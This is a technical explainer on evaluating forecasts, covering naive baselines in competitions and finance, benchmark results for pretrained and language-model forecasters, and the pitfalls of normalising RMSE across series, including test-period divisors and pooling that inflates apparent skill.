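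M5, held in 2020, was closer to a real business problem. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how teams forecast 28 days of Walmart unit sales for 42,840 series, ranging from single products in single stores to the company total. Teams could use prices, holidays and other information that the naive forecasts ignored. The organisers divided the RMSE of each series by a measure of its day-to-day changes, then averaged the results, giving more weight to series with higher sales revenue.

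The strongest benchmark automatically picked an exponential-smoothing model for each product in each store and summed the forecasts to get the totals. Of the 5,507 teams, 92.5% failed to beat it.

| Baseline | Teams that beat it with their chosen forecasts | Teams that would have beaten it with their best forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 2,666 (48.4%) | 3,510 (63.7%) |
| Seasonal naive | 1,972 (35.8%) | 2,685 (48.8%) |
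| Best exponential-smoothing benchmark | 415 (7.5%) | 672 (12.2%) |

The organisers take the gap between the two columns as a sign that many teams had misleading results from their own validation tests. That is probably part of the explanation, but the last column also uses each team's best forecast, chosen after the fact, which makes any group of forecasters look better.

The low shares reflect the typical entrant more than the limits of machine learning. More than half of the teams submitted forecasts only in an earlier validation phase and never updated them when the organisers released another 28 days of data. Even so, 106 teams beat the exponential-smoothing benchmark by more than 10%, and the five winners beat it by more than 20%. On these data, a very good model would have been useful to a company, but an average entry was less accurate than copying old sales.

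### Business forecasts

Competition entrants forecast data that the organisers chose, while Morlidge collected forecasts that companies had made for their own use. His main sample covers about 17,500 products over an average of 29 weeks or months. All the companies used statistical forecasting software. For each product, he divided the average absolute error of the company's forecast by that of a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value.

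The ratio was above 1 for 52% of the products, meaning their forecasts were less accurate than assuming no change. This share ranged from 42% at the best company to 62% at the worst. Only 5% of products had a ratio below 0.5.

Morlidge considers 0.7 a good result for a product with a steady level of sales. The reason is that, on independent noise, the error from forecasting with the mean is 1/√2, or about 0.71, times the error from forecasting with the last value, as derived earlier. A company could therefore get close to 0.7 on such products by forecasting with a long average of past sales.

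The finding is striking, but the way he measured the error may account for some of it. At least a third of the sales figures in the sample were zero. Take a product that sells nothing in seven months out of ten and 5 units in each of the other three, in random order. Average sales are 1.5 units, and a forecast of 1.5 has an average absolute error of

$$0.7 \times 1.5 + 0.3 \times 3.5 = 2.1$$

A forecast that repeats the last value is wrong by 5 units whenever a month with sales follows one without, or the reverse. This happens 42% of the time, so the average error is also 2.1 units. A planner who knew the true average would therefore only tie with this forecast, and by chance would do worse on about half of such products. The planner's RMSE, however, would be 29% lower.

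In Morlidge's two earlier samples, a smaller share of forecasts were worse than a no-change forecast: 27% for 124 products of a consumer-goods manufacturer and 26% for 880 products of a consumer-durables business. He suspected that people had made inappropriate manual changes to the software's forecasts. For the larger sample, he said it was hard to separate the effect of these changes from that of poor model choice or of series that nobody could forecast.

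He was also surprised that, when forecasting one month ahead, each of the 24 methods in M3 was less accurate than the last value on more than 30% of the 334 monthly industry series. But each method forecast each series from only one origin, so there was a single error per series. With normally distributed noise around a fixed level, the last value is about 35% likely to be closer to the next observation than the true mean is, so even a perfect forecaster could have done worse than the last value that often.

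Morlidge's practical advice is more reliable than the exact percentage. He argues that companies will gain more by finding and replacing their worst forecasts than by refining the good ones. They should check the replacements on new data, though, because some forecasts had a ratio above 1 only by chance.

### Exchange rates and stock returns

In finance, a naive forecast has been hard to beat for decades. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested the leading economic models of exchange rates and several purely statistical ones on forecasts of the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and a basket of currencies, from one to twelve months ahead. Repeating the last value did as well as any of the models, even though the economic models had the large advantage of using the actual future values of their inputs, such as interest rates and money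 supplies, instead of forecasts.

Economists have tried to overturn the result ever since. Rossi (2013) reviewed the literature in *Exchange Rate Predictability* and concluded that forecasting success depends on the predictors, horizon, period, model and method of evaluation. Simple linear models with few estimated parameters did best, and the hardest baseline to beat was a forecast that repeats the last value, without drift.

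A model that forecasts less accurately than the last value may still rest on a correct economic theory. Engel and West (2005) showed in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* that if a currency's price depends mainly on what people expect in the distant future, it will behave almost like a random walk even when the theory is right. Today's price then already reflects most of what people know about the future.

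For stock returns, the standard baseline is the historical mean. It is closely related to the baseline for currencies, because forecasting each period's return as the average past return amounts to forecasting the price as its last value plus drift.

Welch and Goyal (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested many of the predictors that earlier papers had proposed for the equity premium, the return on stocks minus the return on safe short-term government debt. These included dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. Welch and Goyal estimated regressions on these predictors using only data available at each date, and compared the forecasts with a naive forecast, the average premium up to then. Most of the predictors had done poorly for 30 years and would not have helped an investor to time the market.

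In the same year, Campbell and Thompson replied in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* that many of the regressions beat the historical mean after simple corrections. They ignored an estimated effect if its sign was the opposite of what theory predicts, and they replaced negative forecasts of the premium with zero. The gains in accuracy were tiny, but they argued that even a tiny gain is valuable to an investor.

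Goyal, Welch and Zafirov updated the study in 2024, adding 29 predictors from papers published after the original and extending the data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new predictors no longer had a significant relationship with returns even in the data used to estimate it. Of the rest, about half forecast poorly. A few still did reasonably well, but with so many candidates, some would do so by chance.

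### Why a model can lose although its predictors are useful

A model *nests* a baseline if some choice of its parameters makes it identical to that baseline. For example, a regression whose slopes are all zero forecasts the historical mean, and exponential smoothing that puts all its weight on the latest observation forecasts the last value. Such a model can still do worse than the baseline, because errors in estimating its parameters from limited data add to its forecast errors.

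Suppose a regression adds *q* predictors to the historical mean, and the predictors truly account for a share *R*² of the variation in the series. If the series has variance *s*², using the predictors with the correct slopes would lower the mean squared error by *R*²*s*². Estimating the slopes from *T* observations raises it by roughly *q*(1 − *R*²)*s*²/*T*. The regression therefore has the lower expected error only if, approximately,

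$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2} > \frac{q}{T}$$

If a predictor accounts for 0.5% of the variation in monthly stock returns, a forecaster needs about 200 months of data before a regression on it forecasts as well as the historical mean. With ten predictors that together account for 0.5%, it takes about 2,000 months, or 166 years. The regression can therefore forecast worse than the historical mean for a very long time even though the relationship is real. This helps explain why Campbell and Thompson's restrictions, which ruled out some of the worst estimates, improved the forecasts.

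Clark and West (2007), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed a test that allows for this cost. Let *u* be the baseline's error and *d* the model's forecast minus the baseline's forecast. The model's error is then *u* − *d*, and its gain in squared error over the baseline is

$$u^2-(u-d)^2 = 2ud-d^2$$

If the extra predictors are worthless, *d* is only estimation noise. The term 2*ud* then averages zero, but −*d*² is always negative, so the model is expected to do worse than the baseline. Clark and West add *d*² back and test whether the average of 2*ud* is above zero, which would mean that the model tends to depart from the baseline in the right direction.

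For example, a model's forecast might always differ from the baseline by 2 units, up or down, when the actual value is on average only 0.8 units from the baseline in the same direction. The average of 2*ud* is 3.2 and *d*² is 4, so the model's mean squared error is 0.8 higher than the baseline's, although its predictors contain real information. If the forecaster shrinks each departure to 0.8 units, the average of 2*ud* is 1.28 and *d*² is 0.64, so the model's mean squared error is 0.64 lower than the baseline's.

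A significant Clark–West result therefore means that the predictors are worth pursuing, but the model's current forecasts may still be no more accurate than the baseline's. A shop needs to know whether they are more accurate before it uses them to order stock.

Choosing the form of a model from the data also increases error. With 24 observations of three non-seasonal processes, Ebrahim and colleagues found that automatic ARIMA had an error 10 to 14% higher than a version that was given the correct form and estimated only its coefficients.

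The loss of accuracy was much larger on one seasonal process. The authors generated the data with an exponential-smoothing model and then forecast them with automatic exponential smoothing. The software chose from a family of models that included the true one, but with only two years of monthly data it never chose a seasonal model. Its error was 2.7 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, which requires no estimation.

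### Pretrained models and language models

A pretrained forecasting model is trained on a large collection of other series, so it can forecast a new one without estimating anything from scratch. This should help most when the history is short. A study by Ebrahim and colleagues supports this idea, at least for TimesFM-3. They simulated 7,200 series from nine processes, with 24 to 200 past observations each, and forecast the next 12 values. On the two-year series just described, TimesFM-3 had a scaled error of 1.15, about the same as the seasonal naive forecast's 1.14.

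Across the 36 combinations of process and length, TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16, automatic ARIMA in 10 and the seasonal naive forecast in 4. TimesFM-3 was also the most consistent, with an error never more than 1.31 times that of the best method. The seasonal naive forecast's error reached 5.65 times the lowest on series growing towards a ceiling.

That consistency disappeared when the authors extended the forecasts to 48 steps. TimesFM-3 predicted a steep decline for some series that actually levelled off, a mistake that a test of only the first 12 steps would have missed. Its scaled error on these series was 8.37, against 1.11 for the naive forecast.

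A model may have seen the test values in public data sets during training. Simulated data avoid this problem, but they may not resemble the series a company cares about. TimesFM-3 beat the seasonal naive forecast on 80% of 1,000 real monthly series from M4. On the 101 economic series described earlier, the seasonal naive forecast was the only method it beat significantly. Many of those series have a trend, and the seasonal naive forecast is weak on such series.

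*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can forecast the effect of a planned change. It used series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, with effects of known size added. In each task, the model was given a history of what happened when certain inputs changed. It then forecast the result of another change, given the new values of the inputs. This change either repeated a past one or moved the inputs beyond any values in the history.

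The benchmark measures skill on its 37,665 tasks as the percentage reduction in error compared with a forecast that repeats the last value. Zero means no improvement, and a negative figure means the model was worse.

| Method | All tasks | Repeated changes | New changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
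| TS-ICL (pretrained forecasting model) | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Language models trained mainly on text were thus the most accurate forecasters in the test, but they were also very slow. Claude took about 270 seconds per series, while t0-gamma, the best of the pretrained forecasting models, took 0.04 seconds and still had a skill of 64.5%.

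Every method did much worse on new changes, especially when several inputs changed at once. Claude's skill on new changes was 75% with one input but 19% with five, below t0-gamma's 27%. Linear regression fell to −50%. More past examples helped. Claude's skill on new changes rose from 24% with one past change to 58% with the longest record of changes.

These percentages would be lower with a better-informed baseline. The last-value forecast doesn't use the inputs, while all the other methods are told what is about to change. Even a plain linear regression halves the error on repeated changes, so much of the models' skill there comes from having that information. Ashok and colleagues chose the last value because it gives the same forecast for both kinds of change, which makes the two columns comparable. For repeated changes, a baseline that copied what happened the last time would be harder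 to beat.

Pretrained models still have trouble with some much simpler tasks. Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on *SimpleTimeBench*, a benchmark they built from 28 kinds of artificial series, such as straight lines, waves and random noise. Chronos-2 did well on many of the series, with a median absolute error about 0.63 times that of a forecast that repeats the last value. But all three models underestimated exponential growth and tended to pull their forecasts towards the historical mean.

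They also made little use of related series that run ahead of the target. The random walks with a shifted copy were one example, and data from the Delaware River gave similar results. Water levels at one station follow those at another 100 miles away by about 14 hours. Adding the earlier station's data cut the error of a small linear model by 24%, but that of Chronos-2 by only 6%. The final errors were almost equal, at 6.69 and 6.74, so Chronos-2 forecast about as well as the linear model but gained little from the extra data. The linear model had an advantage, because unlike Chronos-2 it was trained on the river data.

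Comparison with a naive baseline can show that further training has improved a model's forecasts on one kind of data but worsened them on another. Haugland and colleagues trained a network on general simulated data, and it beat the seasonal naive forecast on 43 of 54 general forecasting tasks. When they trained it further on data modified to resemble measurements from oil wells, its forecasts for the wells improved, but it beat the naive forecast on only 21 of the general tasks. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of data gave the lowest errors on the wells, and the network still beat the naive forecast on 42 of the general tasks.

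### How the baseline changes the verdict

*IND-Eval*, the industrial benchmark that Haugland and colleagues built, divides every error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which therefore scores 1.000. Forecasts that repeat the last value have an average scaled error of 1.217, and TimesFM-3 scores 0.713. TimesFM-3's error is 29% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's and 41% lower than the last-value forecast's, so the model looks better to a reader who sees only the second comparison.

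The choice of baseline also matters more on seasonal data than the average suggests. The two baselines are identical for five of the nine data sources because the season length there is 1. On the electricity data, the last-value forecast has 2.05 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast. A model with 1.5 times the seasonal naive error would have 27% less error than the last-value forecast on that data, but 50% more than a forecast that copies an earlier day.

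The effect can be even larger in epidemic forecasting, where researchers often compare dozens of models with one shared baseline. *Mind the Baseline*, a study of influenza and COVID-19 forecasts, evaluated ten baselines. For influenza, between 10% and 93% of models beat the baseline, depending on which one was used. The ranking of the models also changed, and none of the ten met all of the study's criteria for a good baseline.

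A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* compared 28 models of weekly deaths in the United States, including a baseline that assumed the latest week's number would continue. About two thirds of the models were more accurate than this baseline, but that share could have been different if the baseline had also followed the recent trend. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* notes that the right baseline for an epidemic is not obvious.

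For diseases with few cases, it is hard to guess which naive forecast will work best. Keyel and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models*, tested ten simple forecasts of yearly West Nile virus cases in US counties. The historical mean, the most common baseline in that field, was among the weakest. In counties where the virus was rare, always forecasting zero cases did as well as any other method. Repeating the previous year's number was not the best method in any of the 18 years.

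The scoring explains part of this result. Keyel and Kilpatrick scored forecasts of the whole range of possible outcomes, and such scoring treats a single-number forecast as if it were certain. One of their best methods drew at random from the county's past case numbers, so its forecasts were centred on the same historical mean but also showed how much the numbers could vary. The mean may therefore be a better baseline for RMSE than it was in this study.

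They recommend reporting several baselines. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, guidelines from 2020, asks authors to justify their choice of comparator. Both recommendations are sensible, as long as authors choose their main baseline before seeing the results.

### Are naive forecasts too weak a standard?

One objection to naive baselines is that they are too easy to beat. A company choosing a new forecasting system already has a better method than repeating last year's sales, and a researcher can make a mediocre model look impressive by comparing it only with a forecast that repeats the last value.

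The results above support the objection in part. In M5, 1,972 teams beat the seasonal naive forecast, but about four fifths of them lost to automatic exponential smoothing. On the 1,000 monthly M4 series, TimesFM-3 had an average scaled error of 0.914, 29% below the seasonal naive forecast's 1.280. But automatic ARIMA scored 0.923, and Ebrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between it and TimesFM-3. If they had reported only the naive comparison, readers might have credited the neural network with an improvement that a much older method also provides.

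A naive forecast is therefore a minimum standard, and a serious comparison should add well-tuned classical methods, such as exponential smoothing, ARIMA and an average of several methods. It should also include any forecasting system the company already has. The epidemic guidelines recommend that authors compare a new model with published models that have clearly beaten simpler ones.

The naive forecast is still needed alongside classical methods, because they can fail too. On one set of simulated seasonal series, Ebrahim and colleagues ran automatic exponential smoothing in two software packages, one in R and one in Python. The R version had an average scaled error of 1.04, while the Python version had an error of 2.41 because it selected a poor value for one parameter. An evaluator who used only the Python version as a benchmark could have credited a new model with halving the error. A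 comparison with the seasonal naive forecast, which has an error of about 1.0 to 1.05 on series of this type, would have shown that the benchmark was faulty.

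## Normalising RMSE so that series of different scales can be compared

Averaging raw RMSEs across a panel gives most of the weight to the largest series. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 8 on each of nine small products, where the baseline has 10, and an RMSE of 1,050 on one large product, where the baseline has 1,000. The model is 20% better on nine products and 5% worse on the tenth, but its average RMSE is 112.2, against 109.0 for the baseline.

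Dividing each RMSE by the scale of its series makes the errors comparable across series. However, scale can be measured in several ways, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same forecasts.

### Five series out of 1,001

A few series can determine an RMSE ranking, as the first M-competition shows. In 1986 Arnold Zellner called a Bayesian method the most accurate in the competition because it had the lowest RMSE. Two years later the statistician Chris Chatfield re-examined the data and, according to Armstrong and Collopy (1992) in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, showed that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE ranking and the rest had little effect on it. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, likewise traced good squared-error results in the competition entirely to a small number of series, and attributed this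 to differences in scale.

Chatfield later advised readers to ignore the competition's squared-error results, in a comment published with Armstrong and Collopy's *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992). He wanted a measure that does not depend on the units of the series.

Armstrong and Collopy tested whether different samples of series would give the same ranking of forecasting methods. They split 90 annual series from the M-competition into five subsamples of 18, and 101 quarterly series into five of about 20. Within each subsample, they ranked 11 methods (13 for the quarterly data) by each of six error measures. They calculated RMSE by pooling the squared errors of all the series in the subsample, without limiting the influence of series with large values. For each measure, they then computed the rank correlation between each pair of subsamples, which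 is 1 if both put the methods in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives the average correlations for three of the measures. "Percent Better" is the share of series on which a method beat the random-walk forecast.

| Measure | 1 quarter ahead | 8 quarters ahead | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
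| Mean absolute percentage error | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Percent Better | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

When methods were ranked by RMSE, their ranking in one subsample was a very poor guide to their ranking in another. Armstrong and Collopy estimated that an evaluator would need 170 annual series with RMSE to match the reliability of 18 series with Percent Better. That estimate is rough at best, because the formula they used depends on the number of items ranked, here 11 methods, and they entered the number of series instead.

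Unlike the other two measures, RMSE squares the errors and keeps their scale, so we can't tell from the table alone which of these made it unreliable. Another of their results suggests that scale was the cause. When they removed the scale by dividing each method's errors by those of the random walk on the same series, squared and absolute errors ranked the methods almost identically, with correlations of 0.996 on the annual data and 0.991 on the quarterly data.

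Percent Better was the most reliable measure partly because it doesn't account for the size of the errors. A method that wins narrowly on most series and fails badly on the rest will therefore score very well. Percent Better's rankings correlated at only 0.69 with a consensus of all six measures, not much above the 0.62 for RMSE, while the other four measures reached 0.88 to 0.90.

In a later chapter, *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong (2001) went further and made it a principle not to use mean squared error. The 1992 results don't support such a broad ban because they concern comparisons across series, and Armstrong and Collopy warned that their conclusions might not apply to a single series. They also rated RMSE well for its relevance to decisions. An evaluator can calculate RMSE within each series and remove the scale before combining the results. The 1992 study didn't test any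 of the divisors below, however, so the evidence that this makes rankings reliable is indirect.

### Five common divisors

If the model has an error of RMSE*ᵢ* on series *i*, and *Dᵢ* is a number that expresses the scale of that series, then

$$\text{NRMSE}_i = \frac{\text{RMSE}_i}{D_i}$$

The evaluator must use the same *Dᵢ* for the model and the baseline. Whichever method has the lower RMSE on a series then also has the lower NRMSE.

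| Divisor | What it measures | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Typical level | Means near zero, units with an arbitrary zero, trends, level shifts |
| Range | Largest value minus smallest | Outliers, histories of different lengths, trends, level shifts |
| Interquartile range | Spread of the middle half of the values | Series with mostly identical values, trends, level shifts |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance from the mean | Near-constant series, outliers, trends, level shifts |
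| One constant for the whole panel | Typical level across all series | Panels whose series differ in scale |

Normalising RMSE by the mean can give the opposite impression of a model from normalising it by the standard deviation. Suppose two series have means of 1,000 and 20, both have a standard deviation of 10, and the model has an RMSE of 8 on both. Dividing by the mean gives 0.008 and 0.4, while dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.8 for both.

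A shop might prefer the first pair of numbers, because being wrong by 8 units matters less when it sells 1,000. But a score of 0.008 doesn't show that the model is good, since forecasting 1,000 every month would give an RMSE of about 10 and a score of 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation shows that on both series the model's error is only about 20% lower than the error from always forecasting the mean.

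Dividing by the mean also requires a scale with a true zero. An RMSE of 3 °C on a temperature series that averages 15 °C gives an NRMSE of 0.20. For the same data, the NRMSE is 0.010 in kelvin, because the RMSE is still 3 but the mean is 288.15, and 0.09 in Fahrenheit. If the series averaged 0.5 °C with the same RMSE, the NRMSE in Celsius would be 6, and at a mean of zero it would be undefined. The range, interquartile range and standard deviation avoid this problem because they don't change when the zero point moves.

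An outlier changes some divisors much more than others. The next table uses the shop's first eight quarters of sales from the earlier example and a model with an RMSE of 10 in the third year. In the right-hand columns, a bulk order raises the eighth quarter's sales from 146 to 246. The interquartile range here is the median of the upper four values minus the median of the lower four.

| Divisor | Value | NRMSE | Value with bulk order | NRMSE with bulk order |
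|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 112.5 | 0.089 | 125 | 0.080 |
| Range | 66 | 0.152 | 166 | 0.060 |
| Interquartile range | 41 | 0.244 | 41 | 0.244 |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 | 0.436 | 49.6 | 0.202 |

A single order cuts the NRMSE by 60% when the RMSE is divided by the range, and by more than half when it is divided by the standard deviation, although the model's error is the same. The range also grows with the length of the record. For normally distributed noise, it averages about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 observations and 5.0 with 100, so a product with a long history will seem easier to forecast than an identical one with a short history.

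Outliers have little effect on the interquartile range, but it can be zero. If a spare part sells in only one month out of five, both quartiles of its monthly sales are zero, so dividing RMSE by the range is impossible.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes similar trouble when a series is nearly constant. Suppose a customer ordered 50 units in 59 months out of 60 and 51 in the other. The standard deviation is 0.128, so a model with an RMSE of 5 in the test period has an NRMSE of 39. If the model has an NRMSE of 0.8 on each of 99 other series, this one raises the average from 0.80 to 1.18. The series with the least variation now dominates the average, as the series with the largest sales did before normalisation.

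Some error measures set a minimum for the divisor to prevent this. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise one such measure as ad hoc, since the right minimum depends on the scale of the series. A threshold of 0.5 cannot suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1. Taking the median NRMSE across the panel is simpler, but it hides extreme cases, so the evaluator should also report the mean or list the series with very high scores.

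The last divisor in the first table is a single number for the whole panel, such as the average absolute value of all observations. Machine-learning papers sometimes use "NRMSE" for the RMSE of all series together divided by this number. Dividing by it makes the result independent of the currency and rarely fails when some products have many zeros, because other products will have sales. It can also help in comparing results between panels, but it leaves the imbalance within a panel unchanged. If the ten-product evaluator at the start of this section divided every RMSE by 100, the averages would be 1.122 and 1.090, and the large product would still determine which model had the lower average.

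### Trends, level shifts and seasons

On a trending series, the standard deviation mostly measures how far the series has risen or fallen. Suppose sales rise by 1 unit a month, with noise of standard deviation 5. Over 120 months the standard deviation of the series is 35, so a model that forecasts the trend perfectly, with an RMSE of 5, has a normalised RMSE of 0.14. With only 60 months of data, the standard deviation is 18 and the same model's normalised RMSE is 0.28. Without the trend it would be 1.0.

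Normalising also makes poor forecasts look better. Repeating the last value of this series for the next 12 months gives an RMSE of about 10, twice that of the perfect trend forecast, but dividing by 35 gives an NRMSE of 0.29. A reader who knows only that NRMSE values below 1 are usually good would think this was a good forecast.

A level shift has the same effect. If sales averaged 100 for half of the history and 200 for the other half, with the same noise, the standard deviation is about 50, which overstates the uncertainty within either period. The mean is 150, which is not the typical level in either period. Hewamalage and colleagues show the consequence with two series that have identical test values and forecasts but different scaled errors, because one had a level shift in its training period.

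Seasonal swings also inflate the standard deviation, which lowers the normalised RMSE. In the quarterly example, the model's 0.436 looks respectable, but the seasonal naive forecast, with an RMSE of 4.6, scores 0.20. Normalising makes errors comparable across series, but the model's error still needs to be compared with the baseline's.

One option is to remove the trend and seasonal pattern from the training data and divide the RMSE by the standard deviation of what remains. In the trend example, this gives a divisor of 5 whatever the length of the history. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest computing the scale over a rolling window whose length suits the series.

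### Training data or test data

The evaluator can compute any of these divisors from the training period or the test period. The two give very different scores when the spread of a series has changed between the periods. Suppose a product's sales had a standard deviation of 10 in the training period, which rose to 100 in the test period after a supermarket chain began to stock it. An RMSE of 80 becomes 8.0 when divided by the training standard deviation and 0.8 when divided by the test standard deviation. In a panel where most scores are below 1, a score of 8.0 would have far too much influence on the overall result.

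This seems to favour taking the standard deviation from the test period, but test periods are often short. With four monthly values of independent, normally distributed noise, the standard deviation of the test values is less than 40% of its true size about 11% of the time. Dividing by such a small value inflates the NRMSE, regardless of how good the forecasts are.

Computing the divisor from the test period also changes which forecast is best. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, prove this for the squared NRMSE, which is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the test values. The forecast that minimises its expected value is a weighted average of the possible outcomes, with the most weight on those that vary little.

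For example, a shop might know that sales over the next two months will be either 9 and 11 or, with a promotion, 10 and 30, and that both cases are equally likely. Forecasting the average, 9.5 and 20.5, minimises the expected squared error. But the variance of the test values is 1 without the promotion and 100 with it, so dividing the squared error by the variance gives errors without the promotion 100 times as much weight. The best forecast is then about 9.0 and 11.2, which almost ignores the promotion. If the square root of this ratio is used, as in NRMSE, the best forecast is exactly 9 and 11.

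A shop that trained or selected its model by this score would often run out of stock during promotions. A divisor from the training data avoids this problem because it is fixed before anyone knows the outcome. Tyralis and Papacharalampous also show that the distortion fades as the test period gets longer, provided the variation within the period settles to a predictable value. The distortion may not matter for a test of several hundred days, but many business panels have 12 months or fewer.

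### A mean known only in hindsight

When RMSE is divided by the standard deviation of the test values, a score of 1 matches the error of always forecasting the mean of those values, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The software package climpred, which evaluates climate predictions, labels an NRMSE below 1 as better than climatology and one above 1 as worse. This is correct only if "climatology" means the mean of the test values.

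Let the test values be *y*₁ to *yₙ*, with mean *ȳ* and variance *s*², and let *c* be any constant forecast. Each error is the sum of two parts:

$$y_t - c = (y_t - \bar{y}) + (\bar{y} - c)$$

Squaring this and averaging over the test period gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-c)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar{y})^2 + 2(\bar{y}-c)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar{y}) + (\bar{y}-c)^2$$

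The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. The squared RMSE of a constant forecast is therefore the test variance plus the squared distance between the forecast and the test mean:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = s^2 + (\bar{y}-c)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{NRMSE}^2 = 1 + \frac{(\bar{y}-c)^2}{s^2}$$

A constant forecast *c* has an NRMSE of 1 only if *c* is exactly the test mean. The historical mean, which a forecaster knows at the origin, will almost always differ from the test mean, so using it as the forecast from a fixed origin nearly always gives an NRMSE above 1 and never one below 1.

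In the quarterly example, the third-year sales have a mean of 119.5 and a variance of 530.75. The historical mean forecast of 112.5 is 7 units too low, so its squared RMSE is 530.75 + 7² = 579.75. This gives the RMSE of 24.1 in the earlier table and an NRMSE of 1.05.

The penalty is small if the series is stable. With 60 months of history, 12 test months and pure noise around a fixed level, the expected squared error of the historical mean is 11% above the expected test variance. The penalty can be large if the level has moved. If the historical mean is 100 and the test values have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, the historical mean has an NRMSE of √5, or 2.24. The software would label a model with an NRMSE of 1.2 as worse than climatology, although the model's error is 46% below that of the historical mean, the only mean available at the time.

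The bound of 1 is exact only if the evaluator divides by *n* when computing the standard deviation, as in the proof. Many programs divide by *n* − 1, which gives a larger standard deviation and so a lower normalised RMSE. In the quarterly example, the historical mean would then score 0.91 and wrongly appear to beat the benchmark. The bound also applies only to constant forecasts, so it does not strictly cover a historical mean that the forecaster updates at every origin.

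Hydrologists use the same comparison under another name. The *Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency*, a standard score for models of river flow, is one minus the squared NRMSE, with the test standard deviation as the divisor:

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \text{NRMSE}^2$$

An NRMSE of 0.5 is thus an efficiency of 0.75, and a negative efficiency means that the model did worse than the hindsight mean. Efficiency is the same as the R² that was misleading in the random-walk simulations described earlier. The median R² in those simulations was 0.84, which corresponds to an NRMSE of 0.40, so a low NRMSE of this kind is equally weak evidence of skill.

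*Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (2019) computes the efficiency separately for each river site, then reports the median, the mean and the number of sites with a negative score. This is useful because the median alone would not show how many sites had negative scores.

### False skill from pooling

Computing the score separately for each site matters because pooling the data first can make a forecast with no skill appear skilful. For example, two weather stations might have average temperatures of 0 and 30 degrees, with the temperature at each varying unpredictably around its average with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Forecasting each station's own average gives an RMSE of 5 degrees and, when computed separately for each station, an NRMSE of about 1.

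If the evaluator pools all the observations, their mean is 15. Their variance is 25 from within each station plus 15² = 225 from the difference between the stations, or 250 in total, so the standard deviation is 15.8. The pooled NRMSE is 5/15.8 = 0.32, which corresponds to an efficiency of 0.90. The forecaster seems highly skilled merely for knowing that one station is warmer than the other. If the station averages were 0 and 100, the NRMSE would fall to 0.10.

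Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated the effect with three other scores that meteorologists use for yes-or-no events, such as whether the temperature will exceed zero. They simulated two islands with unpredictable weather, drawing both the forecasts and the weather at random from each island's own climate. All three scores should have been zero, but when they pooled the islands, every score rose as the difference between the two climates increased.

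The same problem appears in real rain forecasts for the United States, covering January and February from 1979 to 2003. Pooling all locations gave a score of 0.415, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping locations with similar climates and averaging the groups' scores gave about 0.28.

Pooling can also give too much weight to the more variable places. In another simulation by Hamill and Juras, forecasts had no skill on one island and a score of 0.53 on the other, where the weather varied three times as much. The pooled score was 0.50, although the average of the two was about 0.27. Pooling has a similar effect on RMSE, because the larger squared errors from a variable site make up most of the total.

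False skill makes good and mediocre models harder to tell apart. If one model had an RMSE of 5 at both weather stations and another had 4, their efficiencies would be about 0 and 0.36 at each station. With the two stations' data pooled, the efficiencies would be 0.90 and 0.94, and a reader might conclude that both models are excellent.

Some machine-learning papers use a *root relative squared error*, which divides the pooled error of all series by their deviations from a single mean computed over the whole panel. If the panel contains products with very different sales levels, simply forecasting each product's usual sales would earn a low error score.

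The same effect can occur within one series. In *The divide and measure nonconformity*, Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) give the example of a river model with an efficiency of 0.77 in one period, 0.75 during a later flood, and 0.80 over both periods together. The flood changed the mean and raised the overall variance, so the hindsight mean became a weaker benchmark. They prove that the overall efficiency can be higher than that of every part but never lower than the lowest, and relate this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups changes or reverses when the groups are combined.

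Their remedy is to keep the divisor fixed, for instance at the variance of the training period. The overall squared error is a weighted average of the squared errors in the parts, so with a constant divisor the overall score lies between the scores of the parts. On 531 river basins, this version mostly gave lower efficiencies than the usual one. It also varied less from year to year in a dry basin, where the usual efficiency fell below zero in four years. Each site in a panel still needs its own divisor.

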